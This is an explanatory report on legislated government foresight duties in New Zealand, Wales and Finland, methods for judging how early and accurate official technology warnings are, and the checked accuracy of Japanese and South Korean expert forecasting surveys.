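# The track record of legislated government foresight on emerging technology risks

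## What are legislated foresight duties, and who has them?

A legislated foresight duty is a requirement, in a statute or in a parliament's standing rules, that a named body examine the long-term future and report on it. Few governments have one. A 2020 New Zealand law required every government department to write briefings on long-term trends and risks. A 2015 Welsh law created a Future Generations Commissioner and a compulsory report on future trends. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Most governments that look ahead do so without such a duty, through offices that ministers or officials set up and can close.

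The usual argument for a duty is that politicians attend to the next election and leave slower problems to their successors. Disruptive technologies seem a clear case, since their harms are often easiest to prevent before they become obvious. It is less certain that a duty helps, because ministries, regulators and subject committees already publish strategies, hold consultations and run inquiries, and this ordinary policy process might produce the same warnings at the same time. *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) reports that many Finnish politicians in the 1990s thought a special committee unnecessary because the existing ones could plan for the long term during their normal scrutiny of bills.

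### Foresight, horizon scanning and technology assessment

Foresight, the broadest term in this field, means working out several ways the future could go so that people can make better decisions now. For example, officials might consider what New Zealand's towns would look like in 2045 if few cars were driverless, or if all of them were. Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change, usually before anyone knows which signs matter. An analyst might check patents, trade magazines and foreign regulations every month and note the first permit for a driverless taxi. Technology assessment starts from a known technology and is used to advise a parliament or government on its likely effects, such as how driverless lorries would affect road deaths and drivers' jobs.

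Scanning and technology assessment overlap in practice, but a scan can be early and vague while an assessment can be precise and late, which affects any later judgment of them. In *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, Koskimaa and Raunio (2024) date a first wave of parliamentary technology assessment units to the 1970s (the United States had a well-known one, since closed) and treat committees for the future as a second wave that followed Finland's example.

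Practitioners also disagree about whether foresight should predict anything. Wendy McGuinness, who heads a New Zealand think tank, thinks it should not. In *Survey Insights*, McGuinness (2021) favors narratives about possible futures over projections of the probable one, and would measure success by whether the exercise helped a country avoid a future it did not want. That is a reasonable aim for a planner, but it makes the record hard to check afterwards, because a scenario that never happened may have been wrong or may have helped the country avoid it.

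### New Zealand's departmental briefings

In New Zealand the duty is in Schedule 6 of the *Public Service Act 2020*, which received assent on 6 August 2020 and mostly took effect the next day. Clause 8 originally required the chief executive of each department (the official who heads it) to give the minister a "long-term insights briefing" at least once every three years. In June 2026 an amendment confined the duty to the chief executive of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

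McGuinness reprints the original wording of clauses 8 and 9. A briefing had to inform the public about the "trends, risks, and opportunities" facing the country over the medium and long term and provide impartial analysis, including policy options. The author could set out the strengths and weaknesses of an option but not indicate a preference. Chief executives picked their own subjects, taking into account the purpose of the briefing and whatever they considered particularly relevant to their department's functions. They then had to consult the public on the subject and again on the draft.

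The Act sets no time horizon in years, but official guidance from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommends looking at least ten years ahead. Chief executives could share a briefing, and in the first round 28 departments planned only 19 briefings between them, according to a background paper for the Scottish Parliament's *Inquiry into effective Scottish Government decision-making* (2023).

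Clause 8 required chief executives to give their briefings "independently of Ministers". The Public Service Commission, in *Our long-term insights briefings*, explains this as a way to get the responsible officials' best professional view. The law supports this independence to some extent, because the Public Service Commissioner, not the minister, employs the chief executives. However, New Zealand's Cabinet Manual has a "no surprises" principle, under which officials promptly tell ministers about anything likely to cause controversy, and McGuinness notes that it continued to apply to the briefings. One of the risks she lists is that chief executives might avoid a subject to protect their working relationship with a minister.

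No one in government has to respond to a briefing. The minister only has to present a copy to the House of Representatives as soon as reasonably practicable. Parliament added some scrutiny of its own. Its Governance and Administration Committee receives each briefing and either examines it or sends it to another committee, which must report to the House within 90 working days. The chief executive, not the minister, answers the committee's questions. The House may also hold a three-hour debate on the briefings, which the chief executives need not attend.

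### The two Welsh reports

The National Assembly for Wales's *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* contains two reporting duties. Section 11 requires the Welsh Ministers to publish a Future Trends Report within twelve months of each Assembly general election. The report must contain "predictions of likely future trends" in the economic, social, cultural and environmental well-being of Wales, plus any related data the ministers think appropriate. The ministers must take account of United Nations action on the Sustainable Development Goals and the latest assessment of climate risks to the United Kingdom.

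The word "predictions" goes against McGuinness's advice, but it is useful for checking because a prediction can turn out false. The section does not provide for independence, since the ministers write the report themselves. It also does not require them to lay the report before the Assembly, or require anyone to publish a reply, although the Commissioner must take it into account when preparing the second report.

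That second report comes from the Future Generations Commissioner, an office created by the Act and first filled in 2016. The Commissioner's general duty is to promote sustainable development, act as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs, and monitor how far public bodies meet the well-being objectives they set themselves. Section 23 requires a Future Generations Report in each reporting period, which opens the day after the ministers publish their trends report and closes a year before the next election. The interval therefore follows the electoral calendar, though people usually describe the report as five-yearly, which was true while Assembly terms lasted five years. The report must assess the improvements public bodies should make in setting and meeting their objectives, which makes it closer to an audit of long-term thinking than to a survey of what the future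 may hold.

The Commissioner is formally more independent of ministers than whoever writes a New Zealand briefing. The office is a separate legal person and is not a servant or agent of the Crown, and its seven-year term is longer than an Assembly's. But ministers appoint the Commissioner after consulting the Assembly, decide how much to pay towards the office's costs, and approve the number of staff. They may also dismiss a Commissioner they judge unfit, or unable or unwilling to do the job.

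Wales also goes furthest in requiring a response. The Commissioner may review a public body and make recommendations, which the body must take all reasonable steps to follow unless it has good reason not to or decides on an alternative. This duty covers only recommendations from such reviews. A more broadly worded subsection requires a body to publish its response to "a recommendation made by the Commissioner", with reasons if it declines. Ministers and other public bodies need only take the Future Generations Report into account when they set or revise their objectives, so they would have to consider a warning about a technology in that report but would not have to act on it.

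### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's arrangement grew out of the deep recession of the early 1990s, which followed the collapse of the Soviet bloc and caught the country unprepared. Two members of parliament with academic backgrounds, Eero Paloheimo of the Greens and Martti Tiuri of the conservative National Coalition, built a cross-party majority for a new routine in which the government would report to parliament on the long-term future and a committee would prepare parliament's answer. The committee began in 1993 as a temporary body. Parliament made it permanent in 2000, against the wishes of the influential Constitutional Law Committee.

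Finland's Committee for the Future is based on parliament's own rules, not a statute. The constitution names five committees that parliament must appoint and leaves the other standing committees, including this one, to the rules of procedure. Koskimaa and Raunio conclude that parliament could abolish the committee by changing its standing orders, though they found no desire to do so. Similarly, the government has issued its future reports since 1993 at parliament's request, and only parliament can release it from the obligation. Defining legislated foresight as only what statutes require would therefore exclude Finland, the oldest and best-known case.

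The cycle runs once per electoral term. The government chooses a theme, such as population ageing in 2004 or the future of work in 2017, and the Prime Minister's Office directs the drafting. After the report reaches parliament, usually around the middle of the term, the committee hears dozens of experts and writes a reply about as long as the report. The reply can include resolutions, which become instructions to the government about what to attend to if the full chamber approves them. The government must account for its response in its annual reports, and a resolution stays in force, even across elections, until the committee drops it. New Zealand and Wales have nothing quite like this. But resolutions are often worded so generally, and spread over so many ministries, that nobody can easily tell whether the government has carried them out.

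Independence means something different again in Finland, because the authors are politicians. The Parliament of Finland's page on the *Committee for the Future* lists 17 members and gives the prime minister as the committee's counterpart in government. Ministers cannot sit on committees, but party groups get seats according to their strength, so supporters of the government normally hold most of them. The committee is free to set its own agenda mainly because it has no bills to process, and its "own projects" have become its main work. In 2020 Koskimaa and Raunio put its resources at four clerks and a research budget of around €70,000 a year.

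Other countries have since legislated for foresight or made it part of parliamentary practice. Koskimaa and Raunio counted eight parliaments with committees for the future by 2024, including those of Chile, Iceland and Uruguay. Estonia and South Korea instead passed laws founding research institutes that supply their parliaments with long-term studies.

### Singapore and Britain, which have no such duty

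A foresight body is any office, committee or unit whose job is to study the long-term future for a government or parliament. It does not need a law to establish it. Singapore's government created the Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009. The centre is part of the Prime Minister's Office, looks for emerging risks and opportunities, and helps other agencies use methods such as scenario planning. The UK Government Office for Science supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and runs a Foresight programme that dates from 1994. Both produce the kind of work that the New Zealand, Welsh and Finnish duties require.

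Neither has a comparable statutory duty. Both are parts of the executive and choose their subjects in consultation with ministers and senior officials. No statute requires them to report on the long-term future at set intervals, or requires anybody to respond to them. The nearest British legislation is the Welsh Act, which lists only Welsh public bodies.

This makes the two offices a useful but rough comparison group. Governments did not assign duties at random, and the offices also differ from the Finnish committee in having professional staff and ready access to the head of government. If the offices warned earlier, their access and money might explain it just as well as the absence of a duty would.

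| Body | Began | Legal basis | Compulsory report | Distance from ministers | Compulsory response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand departments (original duty) | 2020 | Statute | Briefing at least every three years, to the minister and then the House | Officials write independently of ministers | None from government; a select committee reports to the House |
| Wales: Commissioner and Welsh Ministers | 2015 Act; first Commissioner 2016 | Statute | Commissioner's report once per Assembly term; ministers' trends report within a year of each election | Commissioner is outside the Crown, but ministers appoint and fund; ministers write the trends report | Public bodies take the Commissioner's report into account and publish responses to recommendations |
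| Finland's Committee for the Future | 1993; permanent 2000 | Parliament's rules | Reply to the government's future report, once per term | Members of parliament set the agenda | Government accounts yearly for its response to resolutions |
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | 2009 | Executive decision | None | Inside the Prime Minister's Office | None |
| UK Government Office for Science | 2007; Foresight programme 1994 | Executive decision | None | Inside central government | None |

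### What the duties leave out

None of the three duties is specifically a duty to warn about technology risks. Finland's comes closest. EPTA's *Committee for the Future*, an entry in the directory of the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, lists assessing technological development and its effects on society as a further role of the committee, which took up this work in 1996. The Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* (2019), a volume of the committee's reports, describes its aim as recognising important themes while the policy choices are still open, which has an element of early warning. But the committee can meet its mandate by reporting only the benefits of a technology, without warning about its risks. One of its best-known technology reports, published in 2014, is titled *100 Opportunities for Finland and the world*.

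New Zealand's original clause mentions "risks" but not technology, and each chief executive chose the subject of their briefing. McGuinness listed the first seven briefings published by September 2021. Only one, the Ministry of Transport's on autonomous vehicles, was about a particular technology. Inland Revenue chose the taxation of inbound investment, which also satisfied the law.

Section 11 of the Welsh Act singles out only one risk, climate change. The Commissioner may study anything that bears on the well-being of Wales, which plainly includes technology, but is not required to study technology. Neither the Commissioner nor a New Zealand department would break the law by never mentioning artificial intelligence.

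## How can one tell whether an official warning was early or good?

To tell whether a foresight duty works, one has to check when a body warned and what it chose to warn about. Both checks need a strict definition of a warning, because long reports about the future tend to mention most technologies somewhere.

A warning here means a dated public statement that names a technology and a harm or disruption it may cause, specifically enough to check later. "Cheap voice cloning will let criminals impersonate relatives on the telephone" counts, but "Artificial intelligence will change how we work" does not, because it names no harm and almost anything would confirm it. A report that recommends a technology to investors also does not count, even if the technology later causes trouble.

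### Measuring how early a warning came

Lead time is the time between a warning and a reference event, meaning a dated occurrence that marks the arrival of the technology or its harm. A warning about driverless taxis has a different lead time if the reference event is the first paid ride than if it is the first death one causes, so an assessor should choose the event before looking up the warnings.

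A long lead time does not show that a duty helped, because the ministries may have seen the technology coming just as early. The better comparison is with the ordinary policy process in the same country:

relative lead = date of the ordinary process's first warning − date of the foresight body's first warning

A positive relative lead means that the foresight body warned first. In an invented example, a foresight body warns in March 2015, a ministry warns in September 2016 and the product goes on sale in January 2018. The foresight body's lead time is 34 months and the ministry's is 16, so the relative lead is 18 months. Choosing a different reference event would change both lead times equally but not the relative lead, which makes relative lead the more reliable measure. It should still be reported with lead time, because a foresight body can warn two years before its ministry and still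 be too late to be useful.

If the ordinary process never warned of the risk, only a minimum can be given for the foresight body's lead, which is the time between its warning and the event. Ministries, regulators and subject committees together publish far more than one foresight office does, so one of their documents will probably mention any given technology first. It is therefore fairer to compare documents of similar standing, such as strategies or inquiry reports, than to credit the ordinary process with a stray remark by one witness.

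Publication dates also need checking. A copy of the Welsh Government's *Future Trends Report 2017* (2018) has a 2018 copyright line, but *Predicting the future of Wales* (2017), by the Welsh parliament's research service, Senedd Research, gives its publication date as 5 May 2017. Relying on the copyright line would date the report about eight months too late, enough to change whether a warning counts as early in a close case.

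### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is a disruptive technology that the body flagged, and a miss is one that it did not flag. A false alarm is a flagged technology that did not become disruptive within the stated period. Two ratios summarise the counts:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

Precision is the share of warnings that turned out to be right, and recall is the share of disruptive technologies that the body warned about. Doctors evaluate diagnostic tests in much the same way and call recall "sensitivity". In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) applied these medical measures to an early warning system for health technologies. They knew of no earlier quantitative evaluation of such a system's accuracy.

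In an invented example, 20 of 200 candidate technologies become disruptive. A foresight body lists 40 of the 200, including 10 of the 20 that become disruptive, so its precision is 25% and its recall is 50%. A random list of 40 would include 4 of the 20 on average.

| Invented list | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body's 40 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 25% | 50% |
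| 40 at random (average) | 4 | 16 | 36 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 at random (average) | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 50% |
| All 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 | 10% | 100% |

The body in the example has shown some skill, since a random draw of 40 would catch ten or more only about once in 700 attempts. But a random list of 100 would also catch 10 on average, and a list of everything would catch all 20. A foresight body's hits are therefore weak evidence of skill unless it also reports the length of its list. Recall rises with length even if the items are chosen at random, whereas precision stays at the base rate of 10% on average unless the body selects candidates better than chance.

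Real samples are often much smaller. Suppose a list of 10 technologies, chosen from 50 candidates, included 2 of the 5 that became disruptive. A random list would include 1 on average, but it would include 2 or more about a quarter of the time. A department that publishes one briefing on one technology provides even less evidence.

Forecasters who state probabilities can use a finer measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The score requires a probability and also a deadline, because without one no one can say when the event has failed to happen. Evaluators can still count hits and misses in a report that gives neither, but they must first decide for themselves how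 long to wait.

### What can spoil the comparison

To judge official warnings, it is better to take every technology a report named, or a list of candidates drawn up at the time, and track what became of each one. Starting from a technology now known to be disruptive and searching old reports for it lets hindsight bias the choice of cases. The search will often find something, but it misses the other technologies in the same reports that came to nothing.

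Meissner (2012), in *Results and Impact of National Foresight-Studies*, passes on advice from the foresight researchers Georghiou and Keenan to evaluate an exercise while it runs or immediately afterwards, before hindsight distorts the findings or data go missing. This timing works for judging how well people ran the exercise, but it is too early to show whether a fifteen-year forecast came true. To test accuracy, an evaluator could write down at the start which forecasts to score and by what rules, and score them later.

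Vague wording is a different problem, and some passages in the first Welsh trends report are too vague to check. According to Senedd Research's summary, the report estimated that relative poverty in the United Kingdom would rise from 21% in 2014–15 to 24% in 2021–22, which can be checked against later figures. The summary also describes technology as a large source of uncertainty affecting "all aspects of life in Wales", which no event could contradict. A more specific example was artificial climate engineering that could affect the world's weather. This just qualifies as a warning because it names a technology and a disruption, but it gives no date. Two readers could easily disagree about such cases, so ideally they would classify the passages independently and without knowing how each technology turned out, although that is hardly possible for famous technologies.

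A good warning can also look like a false alarm because it prevented the harm, as when a health service hears early about a dangerous device and bans it. Conversely, foresight that influences funding can help make its own predictions come true. Meissner found that politicians used the lists of key technologies from almost half of the national studies that produced them, and a technology that gets funding because it is on a list is more likely to succeed. Both effects should be weaker for small countries and global products. A warning from Cardiff or Wellington is unlikely to have stopped a company in California from releasing something, so technologies from abroad are better test cases.

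Secret advice obscures the records of some bodies more than others. The Government Office for Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* describes a web application, still in development, that gives British civil servants access to the office's data and analysis on emerging technologies and a library of technology reports. Outsiders cannot date a warning that appears only there. New Zealand's briefings are public, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's overview, *Long-term Insights Briefings* (2021), distinguishes them from officials' advice to ministers. A comparison of published documents will therefore tend to favor bodies that must publish. It may also miss a ministry that warned its minister privately years before its first public strategy.

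The overlap in people and ideas between foresight bodies and ministries is the hardest problem to remove. In New Zealand's first rounds, the departments that wrote the briefings also ran ordinary policy, so measuring a relative lead there partly means comparing a department with itself. Foresight and ordinary policy remain close under the country's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026*, which makes every chief executive responsible for advice on the long-term implications of policies but leaves the briefing to the prime minister's department.

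The Welsh Government's *Future Trends Report Wales 2021* (2021) drew its trends from a review of international and British literature, and government departments and a technical steering group then appraised them. The report also mentions a collection of trends from the Government Office for Science. That office's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* recommends the Welsh report, along with material from Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures and the Finnish innovation fund Sitra.

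If four foresight bodies flag the same technology in the same year, one may have made the observation and the others copied it. Citations can help show where a warning came from. If a ministry's strategy cites an earlier foresight report for its warning, the foresight body deserves credit for informing the ministry as well as for warning first. A foresight report that cites the strategy for the warning has only repeated what the ministry already knew.

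### What evaluators have measured instead

Harper (2013) reviewed the available evaluations of national foresight programmes in *Impact of technology foresight*, a report for the British innovation foundation Nesta. Attempts to assess predictive accuracy were "very rare", because the forecasts looked so far ahead. The exception was Japan, which had repeated its national Delphi surveys (rounds of questions to experts, who see the group's answers between rounds) for almost 40 years and found their accuracy reasonable but uneven across sectors.

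Evaluators once normally judged foresight programmes by their accuracy. Harper describes five "generations" of foresight. In the earliest programmes, experts forecast technologies so that governments could pick winners, and evaluators asked whether the predictions were right and how widely the results spread. Later programmes tried to connect universities with companies, and evaluators looked for new networks and adopted priorities. After that, they asked whether a wider range of groups had taken part and whether a culture of foresight had become established. It was reasonable for the measure of success to change with the programmes' purpose, but as a result decades of evaluation contain little evidence about warnings.

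Georghiou and Keenan's *Evaluation of national foresight activities* (2006), which draws on British, German and Hungarian cases, argues that the method of evaluation should depend on its purpose, timing and level of analysis. The paper favors "behavioural additionality", roughly whether people and organisations act differently because the exercise took place, and cautions that foresight is only one of several influences on policy. Meissner summarises Georghiou and Keenan's criteria as how efficiently the exercise was run, what impact it had, and whether it was appropriate in the first place. They also warn that counts of meetings, reports and website visits measure activity, not whether it mattered.

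Meissner's own comparison of national foresight studies was careful, but it did not measure their accuracy. It scored each study on eight equally weighted criteria, including resources, methods, the involvement of outside groups and the independence of the institution. A programme could have scored well on all eight and still missed every disruptive technology of its decade. Much of the information also came from the people who had led the studies, through a questionnaire that drew replies from 35 of 38 countries. The comparison also used interviews in four of them.

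According to Harper, the sponsors of the second cycle of the UK Foresight programme wanted an evaluation based on indicators but settled for a less intrusive one because the participants were unpaid volunteers who might object. The evaluation of the third cycle, which began in 2002, concluded that the work had "directly informed national policies and programmes". That is evidence of influence, but a mistaken report can also be influential. The evidence of influence is itself thin. A summary of research on foresight in different governments, published by the UK government, notes a "limited evidence base" and says that most case studies cover single projects or units.

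### Should accuracy count at all?

Many practitioners share McGuinness's view that foresight should not predict, and would object to judging whether its warnings were early or good. In the Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking*, a post for British government analysts, an intern at the Government Office for Science writes that these methods "do not aim to predict the future". A University of Bath blog describes the office's work as exploring uncertainty and building resilience, and treats forecasting as a separate activity that other organisations specialise in. Meissner likewise says that foresight lets people shape the future to a modest degree, and does not try to predict one already fixed. On this view, foresight is meant to widen participants' thinking, and their discussion may matter as much as the document they produce.

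Four scenarios that contradict one another cannot all come true, so scoring each as a forecast would guarantee failures. A body can also have low precision, meaning that few of its warnings come true, and still have good judgment. If it issues 20 warnings, each about a disaster with a 5% chance of happening, it should expect about 19 false alarms even if its judgment is perfect, and one correct warning may justify the effort spent on all 20. Precision is therefore a poor measure of a body whose job is to prepare a country for unlikely events, unless one also knows the burden the false alarms imposed.

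The objection has less force against recall and relative lead. The first benefit of futures work listed in the Government Office for Science's guide is spotting trends, surprises and "disruptors earlier, giving us more time to respond". One can check "earlier" against dates without assuming that anyone predicted a single future, because a warning only has to say that something may happen. If an office repeatedly flags disruptive technologies after the ministries have done so, it has not delivered that benefit.

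The wording of the law further limits the objection that foresight does not predict. Part of the purpose of New Zealand's briefings is to inform the public about "risks", and the 2026 amendment kept that purpose. Reporting a risk means asserting that a harm is possible and deserves attention. A briefing can therefore widen its readers' thinking and still fail its statutory purpose by leaving out a serious risk. Because each department originally chose its own subject, it would be unfair to blame any single briefing for an omission, but one can ask what a whole round of briefings missed.

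The Welsh Act goes further, since it requires "predictions". The 2017 report calls forecasting "an extremely difficult task" but attempts it. The 2021 report restates the duty to predict but, by its own account, does not cover the potential implications of the trends. This omission is lawful because the Act does not require implications, but a description of a trend is not a warning unless it names a harm. Because the Welsh Act requires predictions, a minister who publishes a wrong one has failed at the task the law set, whereas a New Zealand official who reports a real risk that never materialises may have done the job properly.

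## How accurate have government technology forecasts been when someone checked?

Researchers who checked the technology surveys that the Japanese and South Korean governments ran from the 1970s to the early 2000s found that about 70% of the statements had come true at least in part. This is the closest thing to a base rate for official foresight, but much of the 70% consists of partial successes, and the checks did not count technologies that arrived without being on the lists. South Korea later made its survey a legal duty, but both of the surveys it scored in 2010 predate the law.

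*Developments and challenges of foresight evaluation*, a review of 186 academic papers from three decades, calls the evaluation of foresight "still an emerging discipline". The British government launched its Technology Foresight Programme in 1994. POST, parliament's science and technology office, reviewed the programme's impacts about three years later, far too early to test long-range forecasts. Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, assessed the experts' estimates fifteen years after the launch. The fullest figures come from Japan and South Korea, where later survey rounds included a check on earlier forecasts.

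### Japan's surveys

Japan has surveyed experts about future technology every five years since 1971. Each is a Delphi survey built around a list of short statements, called topics, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine". Experts estimate when each topic will come true, and their median answer in the final round becomes the forecast. The first survey had 644 topics and looked ahead to 2000, while the fifth, published in 1992, had 1,149 and looked ahead to 2020. About 1,300 to 2,500 experts replied each time.

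The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government institute, has run the surveys since the fifth. During the ninth, in 2009, twelve expert panels judged the 4,320 topics from the first five surveys as "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized". A topic was partially realised if only some of its contents had come true, or if it had come true from some points of view but not others. Yokoo (2011), writing from within NISTEP, reports the results in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*. Around 70% of topics were fully or partially realised. The remaining 30% or so was no smaller a share in the older surveys, which Yokoo takes to mean that those topics were out of reach for decades or had become obsolete.

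The combined figure hides a large change in its makeup. 未来工学研究所's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, separates full from partial realisation about twenty years after each survey:

| Japanese survey | Topics in survey | Scored in | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
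| Third | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fifth survey's 68% success rate includes 58 percentage points from forecasts that were partly realised. If each of those counted as half a success, the rate would be 39%.

The same study found that the questions had become harder, so the fall in full realisation from 28% to 10% does not necessarily mean that the experts got worse. Short-term topics made up about 24% of the first survey but under 2% of the fifth. From the third survey onwards, the surveys also had more topics about explaining a phenomenon or a technology coming into widespread use. Widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so assessors often settled for "partially realised". The few fully realised topics from the fifth survey were ones the experts had rated important,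 whereas many of the important topics in the first survey remained unrealised.

The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所) carried out a further check for NISTEP in 2022. Its report, *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), covers 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that earlier assessors had judged unrealised. About 70% had by then been fully or partially realised. Including those 147 topics probably lowered the figure slightly.

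The method had also improved. Researchers first looked for public evidence, such as press releases and news articles, that a topic had come true. They sent an online questionnaire about the cases they could not settle to NISTEP's network of experts, and specialists in each field then reviewed the results. A verdict based on public evidence is easier to challenge than one based on a panel's opinion.

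### How generous was the marking?

Under the 2022 rules, a topic counted as partially realised if only some of its elements had come true, if it had come true in part but not everywhere, or if its definition was unclear but it had been realised to some degree. The third criterion gives a vague statement a better chance of partial success than a precise one that narrowly misses.

Yokoo's examples suggest that the 2009 panels also judged forecasts generously. She lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that were realised more than five years early, all of them only partially. One was artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought process, which the experts had expected in 2017. Another was that human efforts, including natural energy and less waste heat, would help to balance the earth's heat budget by 2016, but it is hard to see how they had done so even partially by the end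 of 2009.

The marking could also be strict, so a topic could fail on a detail even when its general direction was right. Japanese experts had expected large amorphous silicon solar cells with more than 20% efficiency by 2004, and the assessment panels marked this topic as unrealised. The ninth survey kept the efficiency target and described a low-cost, thin-film cell, but no longer specified the material. An energy ministry would probably have cared more about cheap solar power than about amorphous silicon.

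### South Korea's surveys before and after the law

South Korea comes closest to a direct test of legislated forecasting, because its national survey began without a legal duty and later acquired one. The government published systematic surveys in 1994 and 1999. The Korea Legislation Research Institute dates the original Framework Act on Science and Technology to 16 January 2001, and Article 13 in its English text covers science and technology forecasting. According to Jin and Fang (2018), in *韩国科学技术预测调查及其对我国的启示*, a Chinese study of the Korean system, the law requires the government to forecast trends in technology and society periodically and to use the results in science policy. The third survey, in 2003–04, was the first under the Act.

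The Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP), which conducts Korea's foresight surveys for the science ministry, scored the first two surveys as part of the fourth. *Foresight for Science and Technology Priority Setting in Korea* (Choi and Choi, 2015), by two KISTEP managers, reports the result for the 1994 survey, and Jin and Fang report the one for 1999. For both surveys, KISTEP assessed only the technologies that experts had expected by 2010, checking whether they existed by then.

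| Korean survey | Technologies listed | Horizon | Expected by 2010 | Fully realised | Partially realised | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1994) | 1,174 | 1995–2015 | 1,109 | 470 (42%) | 331 (30%) | 72.2% |
| Second (1999) | 1,155 | 2000–2025 | 615 | 264 (43%) | 173 (28%) | 71.1% |

Both scored surveys came before the legal duty, so their results cannot show whether such a duty makes forecasts more accurate. They can serve only as a baseline for comparison. The law may have helped bring about the scoring, which was done as part of the fourth round, by making the survey a regular exercise. But Japan was already scoring its first survey by the time of its fifth, around 1991, so KISTEP had a foreign example to follow.

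It should now be possible to check forecasts made after the Act. The third survey listed 761 technologies for the years up to 2030. The fourth, completed in 2012, listed 652 for the years up to 2035, and its experts expected South Korea to have achieved 519 of them technically by 2022. Those 519 could be scored by the same rules and compared with the 72% and 71% from before the Act. The comparison would be rough because the method changed. From the third survey onwards, KISTEP started from society's future needs as well as from the technology, and it brought in policymakers and social scientists. The number of experts answering the first round also rose, from 1,590 in the first survey to 6,248 in the fourth. Any of these changes could explain a difference in accuracy.

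The Korean figures for full realisation are much higher than the Japanese ones, but this does not mean the Korean experts were better forecasters. KISTEP left out technologies that were not yet due, while the Japanese table includes topics that experts had not expected until later. The Korean forecasts also covered a shorter period. South Korea's effort to catch up with other countries may also have raised its figures. The first survey accompanied a research programme meant to bring the country's technology up to the level of the G7 countries, and it is easier to foresee the arrival of technology that already exists abroad.

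Choi and Choi acknowledge that some of the partial cases depended on the evaluator's point of view or arose because the original concept was ambiguous. KISTEP also had an interest in the outcome, as NISTEP did in Japan, because a good score helps justify the next survey. Jin and Fang conclude from the scores that such surveys are clearly necessary, but that doesn't follow without knowing how well a simpler method would have done, such as predicting that every technology already working in an American laboratory would reach South Korea within fifteen years.

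### What the 70% can be compared with

Four sets of checks, covering different decades and two countries, each produced a combined figure close to 70%. This agreement may reflect a stable level of skill among experts. It could equally arise because experts fill such lists mostly with plausible extensions of current work, plus some ambitious goals, and because one scoring category is wide enough to include most doubtful cases.

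Accuracy depends less on the field of technology than one might expect. Japan's forecasts on energy and transport did badly, but energy was among the best fields in South Korea's first survey, with a combined rate of 85.7%. The two countries probably asked different questions about energy, since it seems unlikely that energy technology is so much more predictable in South Korea than in Japan.

The figure is a useful baseline for other foresight bodies. If an office names a dozen technologies and eight or nine arrive in some form within twenty years, it has only matched a routine expert survey. The same standard applies to the Finnish committee's check of its own list. To show real skill, a body would need a higher success rate on forecasts of similar difficulty, or the same rate on technologies that most experts were ignoring at the time.

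The 70% also does not measure the precision of warnings, because a technology can arrive without disrupting anything. Many of the Japanese successes were harmless improvements, such as better communication between ambulances and hospitals. The checks do not measure recall either. Yokoo accepts that the surveys may have missed important technologies, but NISTEP did not count them.

Forecasts made outside government surveys have also scored well. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed several authors' 1990s forecasts of the weapons and equipment of 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high by several measures, but it differed sharply between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects. Average accuracy across all technologies can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy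 for any one kind.

### Were the dates right?

The date of a warning matters as much as its content, and the Japanese record offers little evidence on whether the dates were accurate. The surveys gave an expected year for every topic, but the panels did not compare it with the actual year because that was often hard to determine. A topic forecast for 1985 that came true in 2005 therefore counts as a success in the combined rate.

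For some topics, the forecast date kept moving later. In 1977 Japanese experts expected that a practical way to stop cancer cells from spreading would exist by 1993. The 1982 survey gave 1999 or 2003, depending on which panel's list the topic was on, and the 1992 survey gave 2007 or 2011. The ninth survey put the development of a suitable drug in 2023 and its general clinical use in 2032. After more than thirty years of surveys, the expected wait was about as long as it had been at the start. The forecast date for a traffic control system for large cities also slipped, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth.

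KISTEP's check is a better test of dates because it had a deadline. By 2010, 28% of the technologies due by then in the 1994 survey had not been realised at all, and 58% had not been fully realised, which suggests the forecasts were optimistic. But the check could detect only lateness, because it left out technologies that experts had expected after 2010. The second survey included 540 of these, some of which may have arrived early.

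Twenty years after each of Japan's technology forecasting surveys, between 20% and 30% of the topics that experts had expected to take longer than that were already fully or partially realised. The fifth survey had 46 life sciences topics with forecast dates after 2010, and by the end of 2009 the panels judged that 29 of them had come true at least in part. In energy and space, only one or two topics arrived earlier than forecast. Yokoo suspects that experts tend to assume that anything in the life sciences must take a long time. Experts were often too optimistic about infrastructure and too cautious about biology. For early warning, forecasting a technology too late is the worse error, since it can lead a government to think it has time when it does not.

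### Gradual change and surprises

Cloning is the clearest case. Experts who answered NISTEP's sixth survey shortly before February 1997 expected cloning livestock from body cells to become possible in 2015. That February, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. The first survey, in 1971, had come much closer, forecasting a similar technique in laboratory animals for 2000.

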